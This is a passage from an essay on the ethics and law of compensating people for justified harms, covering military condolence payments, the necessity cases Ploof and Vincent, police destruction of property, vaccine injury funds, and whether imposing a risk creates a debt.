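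The distinction explains why a new toothpick makes good the loss of the old one, but no cheque, however large, makes good the loss of the photograph. Goodin claims only that offering ends-displacing compensation cannot make an otherwise illegitimate policy legitimate. Something else, such as the need to save a life, might still justify such a policy, or burning the photograph. Goodin discusses a survey for a proposed third London airport in which 8 per cent of residents said they would not move at any price, and he allows that building the airport might still be best on balance.

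An object is not protected just because it is irreplaceable. A doodle on a beer mat might be the only one of its kind, but if its owner was about to throw it away, anyone may burn it to save a life. The photograph is protected because it is irreplaceable and also matters enormously to the son, so we still need something like Thomson's first explanation.

The distinction also depends on how we describe people's ends. If the son wants to remember his mother's face, a good copy would do. If he wants the very print that she carried in her purse, no copy can replace it. And if we describe his end as being happy, even the cruise is another means to it. Goodin relies on the categories into which people sort their own goals, so the son decides whether a copy is good enough. This seems right, but it makes it hard to check an owner's claim that no other chair could replace the one the hiker burned.

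### Whose loss is a death?

Goodin thinks that once an irreplaceable thing is gone, people should still compensate its owner as best they can. But a dead victim cannot receive even a second-best payment. Paul, writing about the millions who died under the Soviet regime, concludes that for them "nothing can be done". In another chapter of Chapman's collection, Goodin argues that compensation is valuable because people build their lives on reasonable expectations, and prompt and full payment lets them carry on with their plans when something upsets those expectations. On this account too, nothing can be done for the dead, because they have no plans to carry on with.

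The victim's family does have plans, and may be owed something for its own loss. Money can replace a dead father's wages, which is means-replacing compensation, but compensation for the loss of his company can only be ends-displacing. If nothing is owed beyond the family's loss, the size of the debt depends on who is left behind. A killer would owe a great deal for the death of a man with eight children and nothing for the death of a hermit, although both had equally strong claims not to be killed.

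Alternatively, the debt may be owed to the victim himself, and his heirs may inherit it as they would inherit a debt for his broken window. On this view, compensation is owed for the hermit's death even if the money goes to a distant cousin who never met him. But if he died instantly, he was never alive at a time when anything was owed to him for his death, and no sum would have left him as well off as before. Feinberg thought that whoever fires at the tank must somehow make amends to the child's parents. The parents could be owed this for their own loss of a daughter, or they could be collecting what is owed to her. The first seems closer to how people think about it, since few would say that the parents are collecting on her behalf.

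Some payments are meant to deter harm rather than benefit the victim. Goodin mentions courts that award damages for lost enjoyment of life to people too brain-damaged to notice the loss. The rationale is that it should not be cheaper to kill people than to maim them. Nobody wants to deter a justified killing, but having to pay for each death would still give people a reason to look for a less deadly way of doing the same thing.

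### Condolence payments by armed forces

Armies regularly kill civilians in attacks they regard as lawful. A lawful attack may not be morally justified, but almost everyone except pacifists thinks that some attacks that kill bystanders are justified. If they are right, an act can be permissible even when its victims cannot be repaid. This leaves open what, if anything, the attackers owe the victims' families.

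The US Department of Defense's 2020 *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians* state that neither American law nor the law of war generally requires the United States to compensate people for injuries from its lawful combat operations. Commanders may, at their discretion, offer "nominal" payments to express condolence, sympathy or goodwill. The main goal is to win and keep the support of local people where American forces are operating. The payments are "ex gratia" (Latin for "as a favour"), and commanders may not use them to compensate anyone or to restore anyone's earlier situation.

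Under these rules, a commander normally makes the offer within 90 days. An authorised commander may approve up to $5,000 for each civilian whom the attack killed or injured, or whose property it damaged. More senior officers, such as the head of a joint task force, may approve up to $15,000 if given the authority. Larger payments need approval from the commander for the whole region or that commander's designee. Officers setting the amount may consider the severity of the harm, but also local economic conditions, cultural norms and the aims of the mission. Recipients must be "friendly to the United States". Officers may not offer payments where the population as a whole is at war with the United States or where an armed group is likely to seize the money.

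The payments have become rare. American forces made at least 65 in 2019, according to The Intercept (2020). Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments* (2024) lists none for 2020, one for 2021 and none for 2022, although Congress had authorised $3 million a year. Having fewer soldiers on the ground may be one reason. Luke Hartig, a former White House counterterrorism official, told The Intercept that soldiers' presence made it easier to assess damage and deliver money, but he did not think the difficulty of working without them fully excused the failure to pay elsewhere. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Afghanistan in August 2021, the Pentagon did offer their family payments of an unspecified amount and help moving to the United States, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Offers Payments to Family of Afghans killed in Drone Attack*.

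The Department of War's latest *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), which the former Department of Defense sent to Congress in August 2026, acknowledges that three air strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. It describes an ex gratia payment as "not appropriate" for each strike but gives no reason. The true toll may be higher. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) cites the monitoring group Airwars' estimate that the campaign may have killed at least 258, and the department was still assessing 15 other incidents. Commanders still use the 2020 rules, which the department had planned to replace by February 2022.

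Goodin concludes that preventing an irreplaceable loss is better than paying for it afterwards, but the United States has cut back on prevention too. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the government ended a civilian-protection programme it had launched three years earlier, which called for measures such as mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that by August 2026 there was some prospect of the programme being partly restored.

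### Paying without admitting a debt

The Department of War describes its payments as neither an admission of wrongdoing nor compensation. Payments can compensate for a justified infringement without admitting wrongdoing, as when the hiker pays for the window. Their small size doesn't rule out compensation either. Goodin cites a study of out-of-court settlements in Britain in which the average payment for pain, suffering and similar losses was £973, although nearly 40 per cent of the settlements involved a permanent disability. Such sums are tokens, but people still pay them because they owe them.

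More importantly, the department denies owing the families anything. A commander may decide not to pay, and the family has no right to insist. The payment is therefore an expression of sympathy rather than compensation under Feinberg's distinction. The eligibility rules support this reading because they depend on the recipient's attitude to the payer, which does not normally affect what a debtor owes.

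How a payer describes a payment matters more when money can't replace what was lost. If the hiker sends the owner $200 and insists that it is a gift, the owner can still replace his window and has little left to ask for. A condolence payment could cover some of a family's lost wages, whatever the army calls it. But it can't replace the person who died, so more depends on what the army acknowledges when it pays. Just Security's *New DoD Policy on Amends Needs to Address Transparency Gap* treats such payments as one way of making amends, alongside public acknowledgement, apologies and help in earning a living. The Department of Defense rules allow commanders to acknowledge publicly that American forces caused a death, but not to present the payment as something the family was owed.

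If the families do have a moral claim, the department cannot cancel it by calling the payment a favour or by declining to pay. A cabin owner who hates hikers can still claim compensation for a window that one of them broke, but under the current rules, a Yemeni widow who hates the United States because it killed her husband does not qualify for a condolence payment.

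## How the law treats damage done from necessity

The American armed forces treat their payments to bereaved families as a favour, and no family can sue for them. But a private person who damages someone else's property to escape danger usually owes compensation that an American court will enforce. Law students learn this rule from two cases about boats tied to docks in storms.

### Two boats in two storms

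In November 1904, Sylvester Ploof was sailing a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain, in Vermont, with his wife and two of their children when a violent storm began. He moored at the dock of a private island that belonged to Henry Putnam. Putnam's caretaker untied the boat, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. Ploof sued, and Putnam argued that Ploof had no legal claim even if all of this was true. Judge Munson (1908), in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, rejected this argument for the Supreme Court of Vermont. He held that necessity can justify going onto another person's land, especially to save human life, so the caretaker should have let the boat stay if the facts were as Ploof alleged.

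According to Vogel (2001), in *Cases in Context*, the case went to trial in 1909 and Ploof won $650. The Ploofs were poor, lived on their boat and carried firewood around the lake. The owners of summer homes called them pirates and accused them of stealing. Vogel thinks the caretaker untied the family's boat in the storm because he knew their reputation, not just because they had no permission to use the dock. An owner may normally turn away people he distrusts, but Putnam had no right to do so during the storm.

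In the other case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, the steamship Reynolds had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, on a night in November 1905, when the wind reached fifty miles an hour. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each line that snapped or wore through, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, alleging negligence, and a jury awarded them $500. The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) found that the crew had not been negligent and that leaving would have been highly imprudent. It upheld the award anyway, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock.

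Neither court had to decide both parts of the rule, because Ploof's sloop damaged nothing and nobody tried to cast off the Reynolds. But the Minnesota judges discussed the Vermont case and said they believed Ploof would have had to pay if Putnam had let the sloop stay and it had damaged his dock.

### An incomplete privilege

In law, a privilege is a permission to do what would otherwise be a legal wrong. Someone who uses reasonable force in self-defence has a complete privilege and owes her attacker nothing. Someone who uses another person's property out of private necessity has an "incomplete" privilege. She does not commit a trespass and the owner must not resist her, but she has to pay for what she damages.

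Section 197 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an unofficial but influential summary of American law, contains a standard version of the rule, which Cohan (2007) quotes in full in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*. A person may enter or remain on someone else's land if this is, or reasonably appears to be, necessary to prevent serious harm to herself, to another person or to property. If she does so for her own benefit or a third person's, she is liable for any harm she does to the possessor's legally protected interests in the land, unless the possessor's own wrongful or careless conduct caused the danger.

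Under this rule the hiker must pay for the window. Rescuers who break something on a stranger's porch to save somebody else's child must also pay, because the person who enters owes the compensation, not the person who benefits. Since the rule covers entry that "reasonably appears" necessary, a hiker who reasonably but wrongly believes that the storm will kill her has the same privilege and owes the same compensation as a hiker who is right.

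The drafters limited what people may do to avoid a loss. In one of their examples, a man may break through a fence to save his dog from drowning in a neighbour's pond, but may not break into the neighbour's house to free the dog from temporary confinement.

The privilege can also affect whether people who enter land out of necessity can recover for their own injuries. Cohan describes a Massachusetts case in which a girl walking home from school ran across a field to escape a large dog, and the landowner's dog attacked her. State law made dog owners pay for any injury their dogs caused, unless the victim was trespassing. The court held that necessity gave the girl a privilege to be there, so she could recover. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that she was infringing the landowner's right to keep people out, because the judges seem to have thought he had no such right against her while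 the danger lasted.

Section 904 of the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, has the same structure as the American rule. An owner may not forbid interference with his property if it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened damage is disproportionately larger than the damage to him, but he may demand compensation. This threshold is higher than the one Cohan describes for necessity in general, which requires the interest protected to be worth at least as much as the interest invaded. Doing $500 of damage to a dock to spare a ship $700 of damage could meet Cohan's threshold but would probably not meet the German one.

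Section 904 does not specify who has to pay. Most German lawyers think the person who did the damage must pay, and may then be able to recover the money from whoever he rescued. A minority think the owner should claim directly from the person rescued. German lawyers therefore disagree about Thomson's medicine case much as philosophers do. Section 228 covers damage to the source of the danger itself, such as a dog that attacks someone. A person who has to kill the dog owes its owner compensation only if the person who killed it was to blame for the danger. The Minnesota judges had a similar distinction in mind when they pointed out that nothing belonging to the dock's owners had threatened the ship.

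English law is less settled. The courts accept necessity as a defence to trespass, but no leading case decides whether a successful defendant must still pay for the damage. In *Cope v Sharpe* (1912), a gamekeeper burned strips of heather on another man's land to keep a fire away from his employer's pheasants, and the landowner recovered nothing. Westen relied on Glanville Williams's rule that a person who takes property to save his life must pay damages, but that rule seems to go further than the decided cases.

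An older English case, which Munson cited, also left the loss with the owner. A ferryman was taking 47 passengers from Gravesend to London when a storm put the barge in danger of sinking. One passenger threw another's casket overboard, and its owner sued him. The judges held that the passenger had acted lawfully. If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the owner could claim from him, but if the storm alone caused the danger, everyone had to bear his own loss.

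Unlike the owners of the Duluth dock, the casket's owner was on the barge, and losing the casket helped to save his life too. This is a good reason for him not to recover everything, but it does not explain why he should bear the whole loss while 46 other people paid nothing. Maritime law has long had a fairer rule, called general average. When a captain sacrifices some cargo to save a voyage, everyone with property at risk contributes in proportion to its value. Suppose a ship is worth $600,000, one merchant's cargo is worth $300,000 and a second merchant's is worth $100,000, and the captain throws the second merchant's cargo overboard. The loss is a tenth of everything at risk, so the shipowner pays $60,000, the first merchant pays $30,000, and the second merchant bears the remaining $10,000.

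General average resembles Thomson's proposal that the rescuers and the owner of the drug share the cost, except that she wanted equal shares. General average would not have helped the owners of the Reynolds, because the dock was not part of the voyage and the dock's owners gained nothing when the crew saved the ship.

### What the shipowners were paying for

The Minnesota judges did not explain at length why the shipowners had to pay when their crew had done everything right. On the simplest reading of *Vincent*, the owners were strictly liable, so they had to pay because their ship had caused the damage. If so, this liability covers only damage that people deliberately cause to save something else, because the judges rejected strict liability for harm in general. They said the owners would have owed nothing if the Reynolds had become disabled in the harbour and drifted against the dock,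 or if her lines had parted without negligence and she had hit a different dock, though the repairs could have cost the same.

Judge Lewis dissented, and one colleague joined him. He assumed the ship was lawfully at the dock under a contract when the storm broke. He took the majority to admit that the ship's owners would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held or if the master had used stronger ones from the beginning, and he could not see why replacing the ropes should make the owners liable. He considered the damage an inevitable accident. He thought that someone who builds a dock and contracts to let a shipowner use it takes the risk that a storm will trap a ship there.

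His argument about the ropes is weaker than it first seems. The majority's main reason was that the crew chose to hold the ship in place, and they could have done that with the original ropes. His argument about the contract is better. The dock's owners were doing business with ships and could have covered storms in their terms, whereas the cabin's owner had no dealings with the hiker and so no chance to set any. Compensation is therefore harder to justify in *Vincent* than in the cabin case, even though people usually cite *Vincent* as the real-life version of it.

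Some lawyers think the shipowners were giving back a benefit they had taken from the dock. This would explain why the owners of a drifting ship owe nothing, since nobody has used the dock to save the ship. It also fits an example the judges gave: if the crew had moored the ship with a valuable cable lying on the dock, the cable's owner could obviously have recovered its value. But it does not fit the sum awarded, because the jury assessed the damage to the dock, not what the shipowners gained by staying there.

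A witness testified that the crew could have tried to move the ship into a slip, and that at worst it would have run aground on soft mud. Suppose he was right, and staying at the dock saved the shipowners only $100. A claim for the return of a benefit would then be worth $100, although the dock would still need $500 of repairs. If the ship would otherwise have sunk, the claim could have been worth far more than $500.

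In 1959, the American torts scholar Robert Keeton proposed a different reading, in which the right to use the dock depends on paying for the damage. He called this "conditional fault", since staying at the dock is wrong only if one does not pay. This resembles Thomson's complex right, and it gives the correct sum in *Vincent*, because the condition is that the owner gets back what he lost. *Ploof* is harder to explain this way, because the Ploofs were poor and the caretaker had little reason to expect that they could pay for a damaged dock. Munson never asked whether they could. He did not need to, since the sloop had done no damage, but it is hard to believe that he would have let the caretaker cast off a family because they could not pay. The condition would have to be that they pay later if they can, as the starving man must in the example from *Vincent* that Thomson quoted.

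Other writers say that the crew breached a duty to the dock's owners but were justified in breaching it. Jaffey (2006), in *Duties and Liabilities in Private Law*, rejects two versions of this reading, including John Gardner's. Gardner compared the shipowner to someone who justifiably wrongs his employer by arriving late because he stopped to help a mugging victim. Gardner also thought that the dock's owner could have used reasonable force to keep the ship away, while the shipowner could have used reasonable force to stay. Jaffey objects that settled law has to determine which of them must give way. *Ploof* had already done this by requiring the dock's owner to give way.

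In Matthew Kramer's version, the shipowner breaches a duty by staying, but the dock's owner is not free to stop him, which avoids a fight between them. Jaffey finds it unclear why an emergency should take away the owner's freedom to resist but leave the shipowner's duty in place. It would be simpler to say that the emergency suspends the duty. He argues that a court able to act in time would have ordered the dock's owner not to interfere, and would not have ordered the ship to leave. This is a strong argument about what the law requires, but a weaker one about morality, where nobody issues orders and a person can have a duty that she ought not to perform.

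Jaffey's own account separates two protections that owners normally have together. Other people have a duty not to use an owner's property without permission, and anyone who does use it is liable to pay the owner the value of that use, whether or not she did anything wrong. Jaffey calls this liability a "primary liability" and compares it to an allocation of risk. The liable person has to put things right if a certain event happens, but has no duty to prevent it. In *Vincent*, the storm suspended the duty not to use the dock, but the dock still belonged to its owners, so the liability remained.

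Lawyers already accept similar claims outside emergencies. In England, a person who uses someone's property without permission has to pay a reasonable fee, even if the owner would never have used it or hired it out. Someone who receives another person's property by mistake generally has to return it or its value, even if he did not know he had it. Jaffey thinks neither claim depends on a wrong. If he is right, the payment in *Vincent* is evidence that the dock's owners kept a right throughout the storm, but not that the crew infringed one.

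Jaffey's account gives the same answer as the judges did about a ship that the wind pushes against a dock. Nobody is using the dock, so the shipowner pays only if he was careless. But Jaffey has to explain why the dock's owners received the cost of repairs, when a fee for using something would normally be a share of what the user gained. He suggests that a reasonable fee should generally cover the owner's loss, and that in an emergency it may be reasonable to charge no more. This is sensible, and it means that the hiker who only sits on the cabin floor owes nothing. But it relies on an idea of fairness in emergencies rather than on the owner's entitlement to the value of his property.

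Jaffey also describes the ship as mooring without permission, although it had come to deliver cargo. His account therefore applies to the actual case only if the ship's permission to moor ended when it finished unloading. The account is also difficult to extend to injuries, because it would be odd to call compensation for an injury a fee for using the injured person. Cohan imagines pushing past a neighbour who blocks the way to a drowning dog, and thinks that the dog's owner would have to pay the neighbour's medical bills as well as for the flowerbed.

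### Fires, wars and innocent owners

The judges in *Vincent* assumed that the public must also pay when it takes private property out of necessity. American courts have mostly decided otherwise. Public necessity covers acts that avert a disaster to the community at large. Under the general rule, Cohan writes, nobody owes the owner anything for such acts, though there are numerous exceptions.

The classic case is *Surocco v. Geary*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1853. During a great fire in San Francisco on Christmas Eve 1849, John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, had Surocco's house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. Surocco and his co-owner were still carrying out their goods and could have saved more if Geary had waited. They sued and won at trial, but lost on appeal. The court held that the house would have burned anyway, that private rights had to yield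 to the necessity, and that the owners could not recover even for the goods they might have saved. It left any scheme of compensation to the legislature.

Two facts make this result less harsh than it sounds. The defendant was Geary, who had gained nothing personally, and making him pay for Surocco's house would have been hard on him. The owners also lost almost nothing when the house was blown up, since the fire would have destroyed it within hours. Neither fact justifies denying them payment for their goods, because the city could have paid and the owners would otherwise have saved at least some of the goods.

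In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army destroyed oil depots there so that the enemy could not use them. The government later paid the oil companies for fuel and vehicles but refused to pay for the depots. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the Constitution did not require it to pay. The owners were about to lose the depots to the Japanese anyway, although they might have recovered them after the war. Justice Douglas, who dissented along with Justice Black, argued that the army had used the depots to help win the war just as much as if it had requisitioned food, so the public should pay.

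The House of Lords reached the opposite conclusion in 1964 about oil installations that British forces had destroyed in Burma in 1942 for the same reason, holding that the government owed Burmah Oil compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the debt retroactively. So the companies ended up with no legal right to compensation in either country, although the British government had already given Burmah Oil some money for its losses as an ex gratia payment.

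### Homes and shops that police have wrecked

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Several owners have recently relied on this clause after police destroyed their property while pursuing someone else. In July 2020, an armed fugitive hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas, and held a 15-year-old girl hostage. Justia's *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023) recounts that police used explosives, armoured vehicles and toxic-gas grenades. The city refused to pay for the damage. Both sides agreed that the officers did only what was necessary.

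A jury awarded Baker about $60,000 in 2022, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reversed the award in 2023. Texas Lawbook reported that the judges expressed sympathy for her but held that the clause did not require compensation when destroying property was "objectively necessary" to prevent imminent harm. The full court declined to rehear the case in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024), and two judges dissented. They quoted a 1960 Supreme Court decision, which said that the government must not force a few people to bear burdens that, in fairness, the whole public should bear.

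The Supreme Court refused to hear Baker's appeal in 2024. She then asked the trial court for the same money under the Texas Constitution. According to inversecondemnation's *Uno Reverse! CA5 Approves State Takings Remedy After Fifth Amendment Failed* (2026), a post on a property-law blog, the Fifth Circuit agreed on 22 May 2026 that she could have it, because Texas courts recognise that the state may owe compensation for property its police destroy while catching a suspect. Baker was in her eighties by then (Reason, *A SWAT Team Destroyed an Innocent Woman's Home*, 2026).

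Carlos Pena and Amy Hadley have so far been less lucky. Reason's *Police Destroyed Innocent People's Property—and Left Them With the Bill* (2026) describes both cases. In 2022, a fugitive threw Pena out of his printing shop in Los Angeles and barricaded himself inside. Police fired dozens of tear-gas canisters into the shop during a thirteen-hour standoff, then discovered that the man had escaped. Pena put the damage at over $60,000, and his insurer refused to pay, since most policies exclude damage by the government. In Hadley's case, police in South Bend, Indiana, wrongly believed that a suspect was using her internet connection. They fired tear gas into her house, punched holes in the walls and caused about $16,000 of damage, of which her insurance covered only part.

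The two federal appeals courts gave different reasons for rejecting these claims. In Hadley's case, the Seventh Circuit held that the Fifth Amendment never requires a state to pay for damage that police do while executing a lawful search warrant. In Pena's case, the Ninth Circuit held more narrowly that police do not "take" property they destroy while acting reasonably in the necessary defence of public safety. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Court Of Appeals Carves Out Necessity Exception*, the court worried that Pena's argument would make governments pay for every ambulance that scraped a parked car and every stray bullet that broke a shop window. But Pena had argued only that the government must pay for property it destroys intentionally. The ambulance and the stray bullet are accidents, like the ship that drifts against the dock, while the officers fired into his shop deliberately,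 as the crew deliberately held the Reynolds in place.

On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear either case. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower courts' decisions, and WVPE's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Hadley will continue in the Indiana courts under the state's constitution. The Court also declined that day to hear a case about cars impounded in Chicago. CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit* reports that in that case, Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch urged lower courts to define any exemption for police powers narrowly and to explain where it comes from.

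State courts have been more willing to question the exemption. Inversecondemnation's *SWAT takings* reports that in September 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia held that the state is not immune just because its police were using their ordinary powers. According to Capitol Beat, helicopters and a plane searching for illegal drugs had flown so low over a licensed hemp farm that they destroyed two rows of plants, causing an estimated $37,000 of damage. The search was not an emergency, so the decision does not settle what Georgia would owe someone in Baker's position.

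The older cases give weak support for leaving these owners unpaid. Baker's house was not about to burn down or fall to an enemy, so she would otherwise have kept what the police destroyed. The defendants were cities, not individual officials. McKinney has roughly 200,000 residents, who could have paid for the repairs to her house at about 30 cents each. There may be good reasons to treat the police differently from a hiker. For example, officers might hesitate in a hostage crisis if their department had to pay for each broken wall. But a department that never pays has little reason to check whether it has the right house, which was the problem in Hadley's case.

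### A fund for vaccine injuries

The United States does spread the cost of one public good, vaccination, across the people who benefit from it. Routine vaccines very occasionally cause serious injuries even when nobody has made a mistake. In 1986, after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to leave the market, Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began hearing claims in 1988. An injured person files a claim against the Secretary of Health and Human Services in a special federal court, and does not have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appears within a set time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise.

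The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so one dose against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death. Congress set these two sums in 1986, and inflation has since reduced their value by about two-thirds. By 2025, the programme had paid out more than $5 billion.

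This is close to the pooling that would have removed the inequality among Jorgensen's victims of mistaken consent. Almost everyone who gets a vaccine pays a little, and the few it harms can be compensated without identifying anyone at fault. But a nurse who vaccinates a willing patient after telling her about the risk does not infringe her rights. A society can therefore have reasons to compensate people without supposing that anyone infringed their rights. One reason here was to keep manufacturers making vaccines, which is unrelated to what anyone owed the people already injured. The argument that rights are infringed is stronger where a state requires children to be vaccinated before they can go to school, since their parents then have less choice.

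### Legal debts and moral ones

Legal practice is some evidence that people other than philosophers share the usual judgment about the cabin. German legislators and American judges both allowed people to damage property in an emergency and then made them pay for it. This combination is workable, since courts have applied it for over a century without having to pretend that the person who paid had behaved badly. But legal practice does not show why that person has to pay. Lawyers who accept the $500 award in *Vincent* still disagree about whether it was for a breach of duty, a benefit or the use of a dock.

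Judges also answer a narrower question than what one person morally owes another. They interpret legal texts and follow precedents, and may leave a matter to the legislature, as the California court did in *Surocco*. The Fifth Circuit held that McKinney owed Baker nothing under one constitution and about $60,000, with interest, under another. Both rulings concerned the same damage to the same house, so what the city morally owed her cannot have changed between them.

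## Whether exposing people to a risk creates a debt

In the cases of Baker's house, the dock in Duluth and the cabin, somebody had broken something before anyone asked for money. Suppose instead that the hiker lights the owner's stove without knowing whether the chimney is clear, creating a one-in-a-hundred chance of burning down a cabin worth $200,000, but nothing catches fire. The expected loss is $2,000, ten times the price of the $200 pane she broke to get in. Yet few people would charge her for anything but the pane. Either she owes nothing for a risk that caused no harm, or most people overlook the larger part of her debt.

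### A right not to be put at risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the Risk Thesis, which holds that we have a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us. If he is correct, the hiker infringed the owner's right when she lit the stove, whatever happened afterwards. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 100 units of well-being is therefore as great a burden as a one-in-ten chance of losing 10, or the certainty of losing 1.

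He argues for the thesis by pointing to how much it explains. If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man and the chamber is empty, the man is unhurt, but most people think the player has wronged him. A right against risk would explain this. It would also explain why researchers may expose a willing volunteer to radiation but not someone who refuses.

McCarthy makes a similar argument about self-defence. You may use force to stop the roulette player before anyone knows whether the chamber is loaded, but not to prevent rudeness. McCarthy suggests that force is permissible only in response to impermissible infringements of rights. If so, the player must be about to infringe a right, even if the gun turns out not to fire.

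### A right only against harm

Thomson rejected the Risk Thesis. According to McCarthy, she thought a theory of rights should avoid implying that a driver infringes someone's rights by driving past her and exposing her to a tiny chance of death. She also objected that people hardly ever owe compensation merely for putting someone at risk. But the fact that no compensation is owed is no better evidence against an infringement here than it was in the case of the tank driver.

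In *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, Perry holds that risk is not in itself a harm. If rights protect people only from harm, the sleeping man has no claim against the roulette player who misses. Perry also argues that the idea of imposing a risk is a moral one, because we need moral considerations to decide which assumptions to use in judging how risky an act is. This matters for compensation because we can't work out what the hiker owes for the risk from the stove without first deciding whose information counts. She puts the chance of a fire at one in a hundred, but a chimney sweep who had looked up the flue might think a fire almost impossible or almost certain.

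People who accept only a right against harm can still say that the roulette player ought not to gamble with another person's life, even if he does not owe it to that person to refrain. But they need a further principle to distinguish him from an ordinary motorist. *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) points out that a requirement of harm to others cannot separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones when all the conduct being considered might harm others. And if a further principle protects the sleeping man from the gamble, it is fair to ask why he has no right to that protection.

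Sometimes a risk seems to matter even when nobody can show who caused the harm. Suppose two factories carelessly release equal amounts of the same chemical, a woman falls ill from it, and no test can show whose chemical caused her illness. It would be hard on her if this let both factories avoid paying. In *Liability and Risk* (1996), McCarthy criticises the usual assumption that people are liable only for harm they caused, and proposes a theory in which liability depends mainly on the risk they imposed. Perry and Arthur Ripstein have argued that closely related ideas are incompatible with central features of negligence law, and *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends McCarthy's theory against their objections.

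If the owner had one right against the risk of fire and another against the fire itself, a hiker who burned down his cabin would seem to owe him twice its value. McCarthy avoids this by denying that there is a separate right against harm. Someone who knowingly harms another person imposes a risk of harm with a probability of one, so a single right against risk covers both cases.

### Fewer safe options

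In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that imposing a risk on someone can reduce her autonomy even if the danger passes. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that people can shape their own lives only if they have enough options to choose from. Someone who hides traps in a wood deprives a walker of safe paths through it, even if she never steps on a trap or never goes there. On Oberdiek's view, imposing a risk takes away safe options in much the same way.

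A review in Jotwell (2013), an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that Oberdiek locates the loss in the victim's "normative life", since a person who never learns of the risk may notice no change in her experience or her body. The reviewer was not convinced that risk reduces anybody's autonomy. Part of the difficulty is that Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use, according to *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, which argues against him. Such evidence can mislead. If the wood is full of warning signs but contains no traps, a reasonable person would call the paths dangerous, although they are all safe.

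The walker may still lose something, because she will probably believe the signs and stay at home. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that risk itself makes a person's life go worse from the claim that risk is bad because of its consequences, such as distress. Whoever put up the signs has clearly harmed the walker through the signs' consequences. That explanation does not apply to the sleeping man, who never knew about the gun.

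The trap example also works best for large risks. A one-in-a-million chance of death leaves all the paths open and makes them very slightly worse, so it is unclear whether such a risk takes away any option. This would help the case for motorists if tiny risks were always acceptable, but they can add up when one act endangers a great many people.

### Every drive to work

Almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. A commuter might expose 500 people to a one-in-a-billion chance of death each morning. If each of them has a right not to be exposed to that risk, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then she and everyone else must stay at home. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012), in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, call this the problem of paralysis.

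A rights theorist could reply that we have a right only against high risks. McCarthy tests this with a case in which Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour will run a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each run a one-in-a-million risk. If the line between high and low risks falls between these two, using the pond infringes a right but using the river does not. Yet we can expect one death from the river and only 0.00001 of a death from the pond, so Smith could avoid infringing anyone's rights by choosing the option with 100,000 times as many expected deaths.

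McCarthy prefers to say that the commuter infringes 500 people's rights but does so permissibly. He applies Thomson's idea that an infringement is permissible if it does enough good to outweigh the burden on the right-holder. Because a tiny risk is only a tiny burden, getting to work is a good enough reason to impose it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as having a critically injured passenger. McCarthy thinks the commuter should in principle ask the 500 people for consent, but need not if asking would be unduly difficult.

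A well-known pair of cases seems to count against this. A man drives past Jones's house every Sunday for pleasure and exposes him to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Another man gets equal pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a gun that has one bullet in a million chambers. The burdens and benefits are the same, but many people would forbid only the roulette. McCarthy replies that intentions may matter too, since the driver merely foresees that he will endanger Jones, whereas the roulette player intends to.

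The commuter may now drive to work, but she seems to owe something to the 500 people she puts at risk on the way. McCarthy distinguishes two rules for paying them. Under the Direct Payment Rule, she pays each person for the risk. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, she pays only those she actually harms, and pays them for the whole harm. He argues that guaranteeing someone full payment makes up for the risk in advance, because they end up no worse off whatever happens. He would apply the Natural Lottery Rule to most risks, since it requires far fewer payments and nobody has to know the probability of harm.

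This explains why the owner of the cabin does not bill the hiker for the fire that never happened. If he can count on her to pay $200,000 should the cabin burn down, he needs nothing for the risk. But if she has only $5,000 in savings and no insurance, her promise is worth 1 per cent of $5,000, or $50, while the risk is an expected loss of $2,000. On McCarthy's reasoning, she still owes him most of the compensation for the risk, even though the cabin did not burn down.

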